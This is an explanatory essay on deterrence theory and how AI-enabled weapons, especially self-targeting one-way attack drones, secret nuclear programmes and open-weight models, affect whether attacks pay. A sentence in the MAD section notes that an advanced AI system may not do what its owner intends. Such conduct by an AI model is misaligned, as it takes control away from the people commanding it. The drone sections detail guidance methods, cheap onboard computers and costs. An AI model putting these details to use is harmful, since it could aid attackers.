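# Can defensive technologies restore stable deterrence when AI-enabled weapons spread widely?

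## What is deterrence, and what does mutually assured destruction need in order to work?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing a potential attacker that it would not be worth the consequences. Coleman's *Deterrence* gives the everyday examples of a child who behaves for fear of a scolding and a would-be criminal who thinks about prison. Nuclear weapons made the idea central to military strategy. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of deterrence, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on would be to avert them. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point quotes him in a comparison of nuclear weapons with advanced AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to hold enough protected weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a condition strategists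 call mutually assured destruction, or MAD.

People disagree about whether this kind of restraint can survive the spread of AI-enabled weapons. Both sides were argued briefly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people concerned with how to do the most good, in the comments under a post by Trazzi (2023), *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk and Tegmark on AI Safety*. One commenter, Chris Leong, suspected that the balance between attack and defence "massively favours the attacker", so that wide distribution of AI would be ruinous for everyone. The argument on that side was that AI will spread more readily than nuclear or even biological weapons, and that past some point the prospect of retaliation will not deter everyone who has AI.

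The reply granted that attack probably has the advantage and that MAD breaks down among more than two nuclear powers, but denied that disaster follows. It argued that a small state or a terrorist group might do real damage, but a great power with an enormous machine-built arsenal would wipe it out in reprisal. Robots that build more robots could also produce bunkers and protective suits for whole populations, which no country has the resources to do now. It concluded that such a world would be at least partly stable, though not pleasant to live in. Neither side offered evidence, and the exchange did not settle the two questions on which the disagreement depends, which are how many of the new attackers would have reason to fear a reprisal and whether defences can become cheap enough to matter against those who would not.

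### Punishment and denial

In 1959 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence, and strategists have used the distinction ever since. Deterrence by punishment threatens reprisals that would make the attacker suffer afterwards. Deterrence by denial reduces what an attacker can expect to gain by making the attack unlikely to succeed, for example by sheltering targets in bunkers. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes the aim of denial as making the target "indigestible". Punishment can be conventional as well as nuclear. By the 1980s, for example, NATO could plausibly threaten deep conventional strikes into Warsaw Pact territory.

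Snyder also separated deterrence from defence. Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces an enemy's capability to do harm. A missile battery can do both, because it can intercept attacks in war and give a rival a reason not to fire in peace. The rival has to know about the battery to be deterred by it, so a secret defence has no deterrent effect, however good it is.

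Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial have opposite weaknesses. In Yamashita's comparison, drawn from Snyder, punishment threatens very great damage, but the attacker finds that damage hard to calculate and has reason to doubt it will come, because a state that retaliates with nuclear weapons invites nuclear retaliation in return. Denial threatens much less damage, but the attacker can be almost certain of it, because a country under invasion will fight with what it has. NATO faced doubts about punishment for decades. Soviet ground forces in Europe outmatched its own, so the alliance relied on the American threat of nuclear punishment. Once Soviet missiles could reach the American mainland, Europeans began to ask whether the United States would risk its own cities for theirs. One partial remedy was to station American troops near the border as a tripwire. Their presence made the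 nuclear threat easier to believe, which is one reason Snyder thought there was no absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment.

That European worry is an example of the stability–instability paradox. If all-out nuclear war would clearly be suicidal for both sides, each may feel freer to provoke the other at lower levels of violence. So even when MAD works, it deters only some kinds of attack.

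### Who gains by striking first

A first strike starts a nuclear war, usually by attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive. A side has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. When both sides have this capability, neither gains by striking first, a condition strategists call crisis stability. Arms-race stability is a separate condition in which neither side has an incentive to keep enlarging its forces in response to the other's.

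Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, tied both kinds of stability to the security dilemma. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbors, but many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Two states that both want only to be left alone can therefore frighten each other into arming. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a threat.

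How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on the offence–defence balance. Jervis defined this balance in terms of territory, with offence having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. A group that wants to cripple a power grid or release a pathogen is not after land, so a broader definition is more useful here, one that compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it.

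Jervis split the balance into two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which mostly affects arms races. Suppose 50 cents is enough, and each side offsets the other's latest increase at that rate. A build-up of $100 million then leads to a reply of $50 million, then one of $25 million, and the increases shrink towards zero, adding up to $200 million. If the offset costs $1.50, the replies grow without limit, from $150 million to $225 million to $338 million and so on.

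The other question is whether it is better to attack with existing forces or wait to be attacked. What leaders believe about this shapes how they act in a crisis, and even a false belief can start a war. In 1914 leaders on both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation and win quickly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into the enemy's territory.

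Jervis's second variable is whether anyone can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. He combined it with the first to describe four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and crises that turn into wars | A security dilemma remains, but states' security needs may be compatible |
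| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear weapons are an odd fit for the table. Jervis took it as generally agreed that no defence against them was possible, yet he concluded that they had the same effect as dominant defence, because attacking makes no sense if the attacker will be destroyed in turn. Deterring a direct attack was cheap for the United States, at less than one percent of its national product, and both superpowers could be secure at the same time. If one spent heavily on preparing a disarming first strike, the other could cancel the effort by spending much less on protecting its missiles.

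The same logic reverses the ordinary meaning of "defensive". A submarine-based missile aimed at a city counts as defensive because it is useful mainly for retaliation. A state that shields its cities can attack without fearing retaliation, so the shield counts as offensive. Jervis explained that this is why some arms controllers opposed anti-missile systems around cities but favoured them around missile fields. A population defence that discourages a terrorist group may therefore alarm a nuclear rival. Judging whether a defence is stabilising requires knowing whom it is meant to stop.

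### The conditions of mutually assured destruction

Mutually assured destruction requires arsenals that can survive a surprise attack, not just large ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) criticized "minimum deterrence", a theory then gaining ground, which held that a country able to devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs need not care whether the Soviets could send 5,000 back. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist who wrote under the same title that year, argued that the balance was precarious and that deterrence had stringent requirements. Minimum deterrence overlooks the fact that a country can retaliate only with the bombs it has left after an attack. If a surprise attack by the larger force destroyed 95 percent of the 500 on the ground, 25 would be left, and some of those would fail or never receive an order to launch. Submarines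 and hardened silos met the need for survivable forces in the Cold War, and a later section considers whether AI could find and destroy such forces.

To retaliate, a state also has to know who attacked it. With two nuclear rivals, there would have been little doubt about who had launched a large missile attack. Even acquiring the bomb left physical traces. According to the Modern War Institute, when the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, American and British weather aircraft collected the radioactive debris on paper filters over the following days and weeks, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. The institute doubts that a rival's arrival at superintelligent AI would leave such physical evidence. An attack through a computer network, or with a disease that might be natural, can be even harder to trace.

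Deterrence also requires that the attacker have something to lose. Jervis observed that a state that would suffer little if cooperation collapsed leaves others with "few hostages for its good behavior". The Soviet leadership could lose its cities, industry, army and hold on power. A scattered group with no territory has much less that a defender can threaten, and a lone attacker who expects to die has almost nothing.

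Deterrence also requires leaders to control their weapons. They must be able to stop subordinates from firing when they want peace, and to get a launch order through after an attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could still retaliate. If an attack cut off the leadership's communications, Perimeter was designed to bypass the normal chain of command and pass launch authority to lower levels. The Modern War Institute notes that nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. An advanced AI system, however, may not do what its owner intends, and punishing the owner will not necessarily restrain the system.

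The last condition is that the damage must exceed what the attacker is willing to accept. That limit is the attacker's own judgement, so it varies with the stakes. A government that expects to fall anyway may accept losses it would have found unthinkable a year earlier.

Even when these conditions are met, a country whose cities have been destroyed has little reason to retaliate, because destroying the attacker's cities will not restore its own and may provoke another strike. Zagare (2023) argues that the classical theory is therefore logically inconsistent, since it requires the same players to be rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others. Brodie openly accepted the point, writing in 1959 that the enemy must expect a country under attack to be "vindictive and irrational". According to Zagare, the economist Thomas Schelling also thought that nuclear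 deterrence worked only if the aggressor was convinced that its victim would retaliate irrationally.

The objection is serious for the theory but less damaging in practice, because an attacker can be deterred without being sure of retaliation. When an attacker could lose its whole country, even a modest chance of retaliation is enough. Few leaders would risk their own capital on the hope that people whose capital they had just destroyed would calmly decide not to strike back. The fear of an angry response deters weaker attacks less, since nobody expects a country to retaliate regardless of the consequences over a week without electricity.

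### Deterrence or luck

The two superpowers never fought a nuclear war, and scholars still disagree about how much MAD had to do with it. One school, whose members Zagare calls structural deterrence theorists, credits the destruction such a war would have caused. He names Kenneth Waltz as the leading example. According to Zagare, an older theory held that an even balance of power keeps the peace, but evidence accumulated that both world wars had broken out between roughly equal sides. The theorists then added the destructiveness of war to explain the discrepancy. Adding it after the fact is a reason for some suspicion, though it does not make the explanation wrong.

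The other school points to near misses. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, retells one from the political scientist Scott Sagan's book on nuclear accidents. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alarm, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before the base launched its nuclear-armed interceptors. Both superpowers had such false alarms, and in each case individuals chose to doubt the machines.

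We can't tell from the historical record which of the two schools is right. If the chance of nuclear war had been one in a thousand each year, the probability of forty years without one would have been 96 percent. At one in a hundred it would have been 67 percent, and at one in fifty, 45 percent. Four decades without nuclear war are therefore consistent with both a very safe system and a rather dangerous one. The schools also disagree less than they seem to, since an officer who knows what a nuclear war would bring has a strong reason to check an alarm twice. Fear of retaliation can explain why nobody chose to start a nuclear war, but someone could still start one by mistake, and each additional armed actor adds more alarms and more people who have to judge them correctly.

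### When does an attack pay?

Theorists have long described deterrence as a comparison of expected gains and losses. Yamashita gives a version by the political scientist Alexander George: deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability of retaliation, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the further damage the attacker risks, and B is the benefit of the attack. If C + R is 100 and B is 10, the probability of retaliation has to exceed about 9 percent.

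In George's formula the attacker collects the benefit only if no retaliation comes. That suits an invasion, which the defender's response may reverse. It suits a covert attack badly, because someone who poisons a water supply may get everything he wanted and go to prison later. The encyclopaedia article *Deterrence theory* has a form that treats the chance of success and the chance of punishment as separate quantities. Adding the cost of mounting the attack in the first place gives an inequality that covers both states and small groups. An attack does not pay, and deterrence holds, when

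**s × G < r × C + k**

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the attacker gains if it does, r is the chance that retaliation reaches the right party, C is what that retaliation costs the attacker, and k is the cost of attacking: materials, skill, time and the risk of discovery beforehand. All five are the attacker's own estimates. The true values matter only as far as the attacker knows them. No leader literally does this sum, but it keeps the different ways of restraining an attacker apart.

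Deterrence by punishment works on the right-hand side. There, r depends on whether the retaliatory force survives and whether the defender identifies the attacker, controls its weapons and is willing to use them, while C depends on how exposed the attacker is to harm. Deterrence by denial lowers s.

If an attacker would gain 10 units from a successful attack (G = 10) and lose 100 if retaliation followed (C = 100), deterrence depends on how likely each outcome is. With an 80 percent chance of success (s = 0.8) and almost no cost to mount the attack (k = 0), the expected gain is 8. Deterrence therefore needs 100 × r to exceed 8, so the chance of retaliation, r, must be above 8 percent. It would be far higher than that for a missile attack by a known rival. But suppose the attacker uses hired hackers or an untraceable pathogen, and poor attribution lowers r to 5 percent. The expected punishment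 falls to 5, which is 3 less than the expected gain, even though the threatened punishment is still 100. If the victim then builds a defence that cuts the chance of success to 0.4, the expected gain falls to 4, and deterrence holds again.

The defence in this example would let four attacks in ten through, and it deters only because attackers still have some fear of punishment. With these numbers, the defender can tolerate an attack success rate of at most ten times r. At r = 5 percent, the defence must keep the success rate below 50 percent, and at r = 1 percent, below 10 percent. As attribution gets worse, r falls and the tolerable success rate falls in proportion.

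The inequality compares attacking with remaining at peace, but in a crisis, a leader who thinks that war is coming anyway has to weigh a first strike against the chance of suffering one. In this example, G is still 10 and s is still 0.8, retaliation is certain, and suffering the rival's first strike would mean a loss of 100. If the rival's missiles are secure, retaliation also causes a loss of 100, so striking first yields −92. Waiting is better unless the leader is more than 92 percent sure that the rival is about to attack. If a first strike could destroy most of those missiles and reduce the loss from retaliation to 30, striking first yields −22 and becomes the better choice when the leader thinks the chance of an attack is just over 22 percent. This incentive to strike first is called crisis instability, and it explains why Cold War strategists worried more about where missiles were based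 than about how many there were.

Finally, C is zero for an attacker with no territory, no followers to protect and no wish to survive. The term r × C is then zero whatever the value of r, so even perfect attribution and the largest arsenal in the world add nothing, and the condition becomes s × G < k. Only denial and the cost of attacking can still deter this attacker. If attacking costs nothing, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If it costs 2 units and the gain is still 10, the attacker holds back only when the chance of success is below 20 percent, so a defence must stop more than four attempts in five. If AI tools bring the cost down to 0.5, the defence must stop more than nineteen in twenty.

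## Which weapons does AI make easier to obtain, and for whom?

AI lowers some of a would-be attacker's costs (k in the inequality above) much more than others. It can replace some of the expertise needed to design a weapon, make guidance cheap, and let a few people operate many weapons at once. It does not supply explosives, engines or enriched uranium, or build factories.

AI's clearest effects so far are on one-way attack drones, pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead and explode on impact. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. According to Reed (2026), it weighs about 200 kg at launch, carries a warhead of 40 to 90 kg and flies at about 185 km/h, with a commonly cited range of 1,000 to 2,500 km.

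### Skill and people

Russia has one of the world's largest arms industries, yet it bought the design of the Shahed drone from Iran. *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the deal at $1.75 billion for the right to produce the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. A poorer buyer with a capable AI model might now reproduce some of that design work for much less, but would still need somewhere to build the drone. Phenomenal World (2026) quotes the factory's director, who says the plant makes engines from aluminium bars and fuselages from carbon fibre and fibreglass. Output grew quickly once the plant was running, and Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* cites an estimate that it had supplied about 4,500 drones by April 2024.

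Even this factory depends on outside help. China has reportedly provided it with components, machine tools and logistics (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026, *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*). *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on leaked documents about a carbon-fibre plant that could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78 percent by 2029. If output depends that heavily on carbon fibre, a shortage of materials limits Russia's production more than a lack of know-how does.

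How much AI reduces the number of operators depends on the type of drone. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it needs no pilot even without AI. But a small drone that a pilot steers by video occupies that pilot and a radio link for the whole flight. Software that flies the last stretch frees the pilot sooner, and software that handles the whole flight removes the need for one. Launch crews still have to transport, fuel and arm the drones, and someone has to locate worthwhile targets.

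### How a cheap drone finds its target

The early Shaheds that Russia used combined a satellite receiver with an inertial unit, which calculates the drone's position from its acceleration and rotation. The inertial unit keeps the drone roughly on course when an enemy jams the satellite signal, but its errors build up. A drone that flies 100 km at one degree off its heading ends up about 1.7 km off target, enough to miss a power station.

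One remedy is for software on the drone to compare images from its camera with stored photographs of the ground along its route. A match gives the drone's position, so it can correct the accumulated error without receiving any signal. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes a Russian drone called the V2U works this way. The method needs recent images and a clear view of distinctive ground, so it can fail in cloud, in darkness or over open water.

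The next step is for the drone to recognise the target itself. Developers train a vision model on thousands of images of targets such as trucks or fuel tanks, and the drone steers towards whatever matches. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence examined a downed Shahed variant, the MS001, and found a camera in the nose and an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer made for robots. Centrum.cz's *Rusko nasadilo kamikadze drony s AI, které si samy najdou cíl* explains that image recognition works only in the last seconds, after satellite and inertial guidance have brought the drone close. It also notes that the evidence for AI in Russia's newer jet-powered drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, is weaker. Investigators have found cameras and tracking devices in them, but have not documented the software in as much detail.

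Until recently a human pilot usually confirmed the target. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that the drones Russia tested between May and July 2026 could make the final decision without a human. On 6 July one of them killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators had sent it towards a petrol station and its software had selected the exact point to hit there, but it failed to clear an apartment building on the way and exploded against the wall.

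The published accounts all trace back to one New York Times investigation, which relied heavily on Ukrainian officers and forensic examiners. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but the physical evidence is good. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drones had no remote-control antennas and that investigators could read the unencrypted data on board, including terrain images and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its products. Russia has therefore used self-targeting drones in combat, though nobody outside its forces knows how often they hit their intended targets.

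Ukraine also has autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that a former defence minister described recent tests of a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea.

The evidence for coordination between drones is much weaker. In a true swarm, drones exchange information and divide the targets among themselves, though people often use the word for any group of drones flying together. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia flew with about five others. Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from this group, so the drones were probably not exchanging information. Six drones launched at about the same time with the same instructions would look much the same from the ground, and they could still strain a defence by arriving together.

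A successful demonstration also does not mean that a weapon has been fielded. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a 2026 trial with technology from a Swedish start-up, in which a drone searched an area, ranked the targets it found, flew to an armoured vehicle and dropped an explosive on it, all in under 320 seconds. The drone had not since been ordered by NATO or used in combat.

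This guidance costs little. Jetson computers start at $249, about half a percent of the price of a $50,000 drone. The software is also small. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses vision models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. American export controls on the most powerful AI chips do not cover the Jetson, which buyers can also get second-hand. Some countermeasures are cheap too. Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of netting, and plastic sheets set at odd angles around propane tanks are supposed to confuse image recognition.

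### Who has these weapons, and what they cost

The price of a Shahed fell mainly for ordinary industrial reasons. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian state, reports that Russia first paid Iran more than $370,000 per drone, or about $193,000 each in an order of 6,000. Ukrainian intelligence now estimates that one built at Alabuga costs about $70,000. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* gives $20,000 to $50,000, although Ukrainian analysts find the low end too optimistic. Militarnyi's *From Kalibr to Kinzhal* puts a Russian Iskander-K cruise missile, with its 480 kg warhead, at about $1.5 million. The same money buys 21 drones at $70,000 each, carrying between 840 and 1,890 kg of warheads in total. But the drones are slower, and none can damage a strong building as much as a single 480 kg warhead can.

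The newest drones fall between the two. The Geran-5 has a Chinese jet engine, flies at 450 to 600 km/h and carries about 90 kg over some 1,000 km, which makes it a small, cheap cruise missile.

Most figures for Russian drone production come from Ukrainian intelligence, and El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) warns that nobody has verified them independently. In August 2026, the Ukrainian estimate was about 3,000 jet drones and 2,800 Geran-2s a month, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia*. By October, it was about 4,000 jet drones and 2,000 Geran-2s, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, which puts total output at some 10,000 drones, including decoys and reconnaissance aircraft. On these numbers, monthly output of strike drones rose only from about 5,800 to 6,000,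 while the share that were jets rose from about half to two-thirds.

Outside estimates are lower than Ukraine's. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated output partly from launch records, in which about 60 percent of the drones were strike drones. Phenomenal World cites the institute's range for Alabuga as 18,540 to 24,460 drones a year, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a month. The Ukrainian figure for March 2026 was 5,500 a month. Even if only 60 percent of those were strike drones, that would be 3,300, still above the institute's range.

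Ukrainian officials also seem to disagree about how many Gerans Russia has in reserve. NV reports about 6,200. In UNN's *Russia produces up to 3,000 jet-powered "Shaheds" every month*, a presidential adviser says that Russia has no large stockpile, because the wreckage shows drones reaching Ukraine within a week of being made. The two accounts are closer than they appear, since 6,200 Gerans is only about a month's production.

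Complex missiles remain much scarcer than drones. Ukraine estimates that Russia makes up to 65 Iskander-M ballistic missiles a month, roughly one for every 90 strike drones.

Iran's costs are harder to estimate. Phenomenal World argues that converting them into dollars is misleading, because the exchange rate is distorted and the drone probably contains few imported parts. It recommends comparing the drone with other goods that Iran and the United States both make. The usual estimate of $20,000 to $50,000 is therefore only a rough guide to what the drone costs Iran. Ukraine also builds long-range strike drones, but wartime secrecy obscures its stocks and costs.

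Among armed groups, the leading example is the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. They have fired long-range drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia, Israel and ships in the Red Sea, relying heavily on Iranian designs and smuggled parts. Smuggling and scattered workshops make their stocks hard to count. They acquired this arsenal before self-targeting drones appeared in Ukraine, so a willing supplier mattered more than AI. They also hold enough territory for workshops and launch sites, unlike a small terrorist cell. A cell could more easily add a cheap computer to a hobby drone, but the drone would have a short range and a small payload, and the cell would still need to obtain explosives.

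### Access to AI is not possession of a weapon

AI capability spreads much faster than factories do. The most capable models are usually closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

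On hacking tasks, by contrast, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched each new open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In a later test, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release, performed well below the newest closed models.

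Open models may also be further behind closed ones than public benchmarks show. The analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's average by that factor would give a lag of nearly eight months. With or without the correction, defenders who get early access to closed models have only months to prepare before open models catch up.

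A four-month lag in AI does not imply a four-month lag in weapons. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) separates what a system can do from who has access to it, how it spreads and the setting in which people use it. For example, downloading a model that can explain jet engines does not provide the engine itself. For drone guidance, the lag hardly matters because the software does not require a leading model. Gupta and Reddie conclude that controls on computing power miss much of the danger, which depends on specialised data, intent and how a system is deployed. Hacking is the main exception, because software can itself be the weapon. Engineered disease is an intermediate case, and a later section covers both.

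### Secret nuclear programmes

The hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain is the fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it usually takes large facilities that inspectors and satellites can look for, whereas a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could replace some of the specialists a secret programme needs and, together with 3D printing, help it make centrifuge parts without conspicuous purchases. AI also helps detect such programmes by searching satellite images and trade records.

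They model this contest with two scores, one for hiding a programme and one for detecting it. Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50. When the scores are equal, a secret programme has a roughly even chance of being found. The hiding score grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI improves continuously until physical limits slow it down. Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis, as they did after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden programme in 1991.

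The model assumes about ten technically capable states, each with a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or an average of one attempt every twenty years across all of them. It calculates R, the expected number of attempts that escape detection over a decade. The probability of at least one such attempt is 1 − e^(−R), so an R of 0.40 gives 33 percent.

Allison and Herzog ran the model with technology for hiding a programme that initially doubles in capability every 36, 25 or 7 months. They compared ordinary improvements in detection with a much larger early effort, and added versions in which more states attempt a programme once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the simulated probability of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

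| Growth of hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Large early effort | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Large early effort, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited AI (36 months)** | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| **Disruptive AI (25 months)** | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| **Transformative AI (7 months)** | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog do not offer these simulations as forecasts. In the bottom row, better detection fails largely because the chosen limit for detection is lower than the one for hiding. Even after the large early effort, detection stops at 82 points, while hiding can approach 120 and passes 100 within about three years. If secret enrichment remains hard to conceal however good the AI, the limit for hiding should be lower and the result less alarming.

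How quickly states could use the technology is also disputed. Allison and Herzog cite a more optimistic argument that weak institutions and a lack of hands-on knowledge slowed earlier nuclear programmes and may also slow the adoption of new tools. They reply that general-purpose AI already has skilled users everywhere, and point to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military drone effort. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the hobbyists could buy working drones, while a government with an excellent AI model cannot buy enriched uranium in the same way.

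## Does mutual deterrence hold when many actors are armed?

The world has had more than two nuclear powers since Britain tested its first bomb in 1952. There are now nine, and none has ever used a nuclear weapon against another. This record contradicts, at least if taken literally, a claim often made by people who expect AI to spread dangerous weapons, that mutually assured destruction (MAD) works between two powers but breaks down among more. A more careful version of the claim is that each new nuclear state adds ways for deterrence to fail, and that if weapons of comparable power spread far enough, some of their owners will not fear retaliation. States have so far coped with the added complications, but attackers who do not fear retaliation are a harder problem.

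### What a third rival changes

Two nuclear powers form one pair, but three powers form three pairs and nine form 36 (n powers form n(n − 1)/2). Most of the 36 pairs are harmless. Britain and France, for example, are not preparing to fight each other. About seven pairs are plainly rivals today: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China.

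These rivalries affect one another. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, describes them in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* as a "chain of loosely linked dyads", or pairs. Sood explains that the United States wants to deter both Russia and China, China is expanding its arsenal mainly because of the United States, India has to deter both China and Pakistan, and Pakistan arms against India. An American decision about missile defence could therefore affect what Pakistan builds, even though the two countries are not nuclear rivals.

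A force large enough to deter two rivals looks excessive to each of them. Suppose a state wants 200 warheads to survive a surprise attack for use against each rival, and expects the attack to destroy half its force. It needs 400 warheads against one rival and 800 against two. Each rival sees 800 warheads when 400 would be enough to deter it, and cannot be sure that the remaining 400 are meant for the other rival.

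Three states with 800 warheads each could still deter one another, provided half of each force stays well protected. But if each state insists on matching the other two combined, the arms race never ends. When all three have 800, each wants 1,600, and when all three have 1,600, each wants 3,200.

A third party can also start a war between two others. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) imagined a nuclear-armed Libya that talked recklessly. If someone else then attacked another state anonymously, that state might blame Libya and take the chance to strike it. Waltz offered this as a reason for new nuclear states to be cautious, but it also shows how a state could suffer a nuclear attack for something it did not do.

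A third rival makes a successful attack less attractive. Suppose three states have 300 missiles each, and one of them uses 200 to disarm another. Even if the victim never fires back, the attacker has 100 missiles left and faces a rival with 300. This discourages attack, but it also gives the third state a reason to want the other two to fight.

### The three-person duel

Game theorists study this kind of situation with the truel, a duel among three people. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analyse a version in which chance decides who fires next, the shooter chooses a target, and the game goes on until one player is left. In their example, the players hit their targets 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time.

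Each player does best to aim at the stronger of the two opponents, because removing that one leaves an easier duel. So the best shot aims at the second-best, and the other two aim at the best. No player can gain by switching targets while the others keep theirs, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Since all three players are equally likely to fire next, each one's chance of scoring the first hit is proportional to accuracy. The best shot hits first with probability 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.5), or 43.5 percent, and removes the middle player. In the other 56.5 percent of cases, one of the other two hits the best shot first. The two survivors then duel, and each one's chance of winning is again proportional to accuracy. The best shot beats the worst with probability 1/1.5, or 66.7 percent, and the middle player beats the worst with probability 0.8/1.3, or 61.5 percent. Multiplying the steps gives the best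 shot a 29.0 percent chance of surviving and the middle player 34.8 percent. The worst shot has the remaining 36.2 percent.

The result depends heavily on the rules. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes an older version in which the players fire in a fixed order and may shoot into the ground. If the least accurate player goes first, followed by the middle player and then the most accurate, the least accurate player should fire into the ground, because hitting the most accurate player would give the middle player the first shot in the duel that follows. With these accuracies, the least accurate player survives 33 percent of the time by aiming at the most accurate player and 54 percent of the time by firing the first bullet into the ground.

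| Rules | 100% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random order, random targets** | 43.5% | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| **Random order, each aims at the stronger opponent** | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| **Weakest fires first and may miss on purpose** | 10.0% | 35.6% | 54.4% |

The truel, a three-way duel, suggests that the strongest state may find the others lining up against it, and that a weak state may do well to stay out while the strong exhaust each other. But players in a truel win only by being the last one alive, while states can all survive. *The Problem with Three* (Deaile, 2021) points out that the aim of deterrence is for no one to fire. If the players in a truel wanted only to survive, all three could hold their fire indefinitely.

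The game also leaves out retaliation, because a player who is hit never fires back. Suppose a dying player could fire one return shot. If the best shooter then shot the middle player, the return shot would kill the best shooter four times in five, and even if the best shooter survived, the third player would remain. A second-strike capability has the same effect, but no version in the table includes one.

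Deaile nevertheless uses the truel to argue that the United States needs fast, accurate land-based missiles so that it can fire before its rivals. The arithmetic gives little support for this, because in every version where the players aim sensibly, the others all shoot at the most accurate player, who has the lowest chance of survival. A force built to shoot first also makes crises less stable.

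### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would probably make war less likely. He assumed only that "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule", not that the rulers of new nuclear states would be wise. He pointed to Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom many in the West considered irrational. Both became cautious when punishment might threaten their hold on power.

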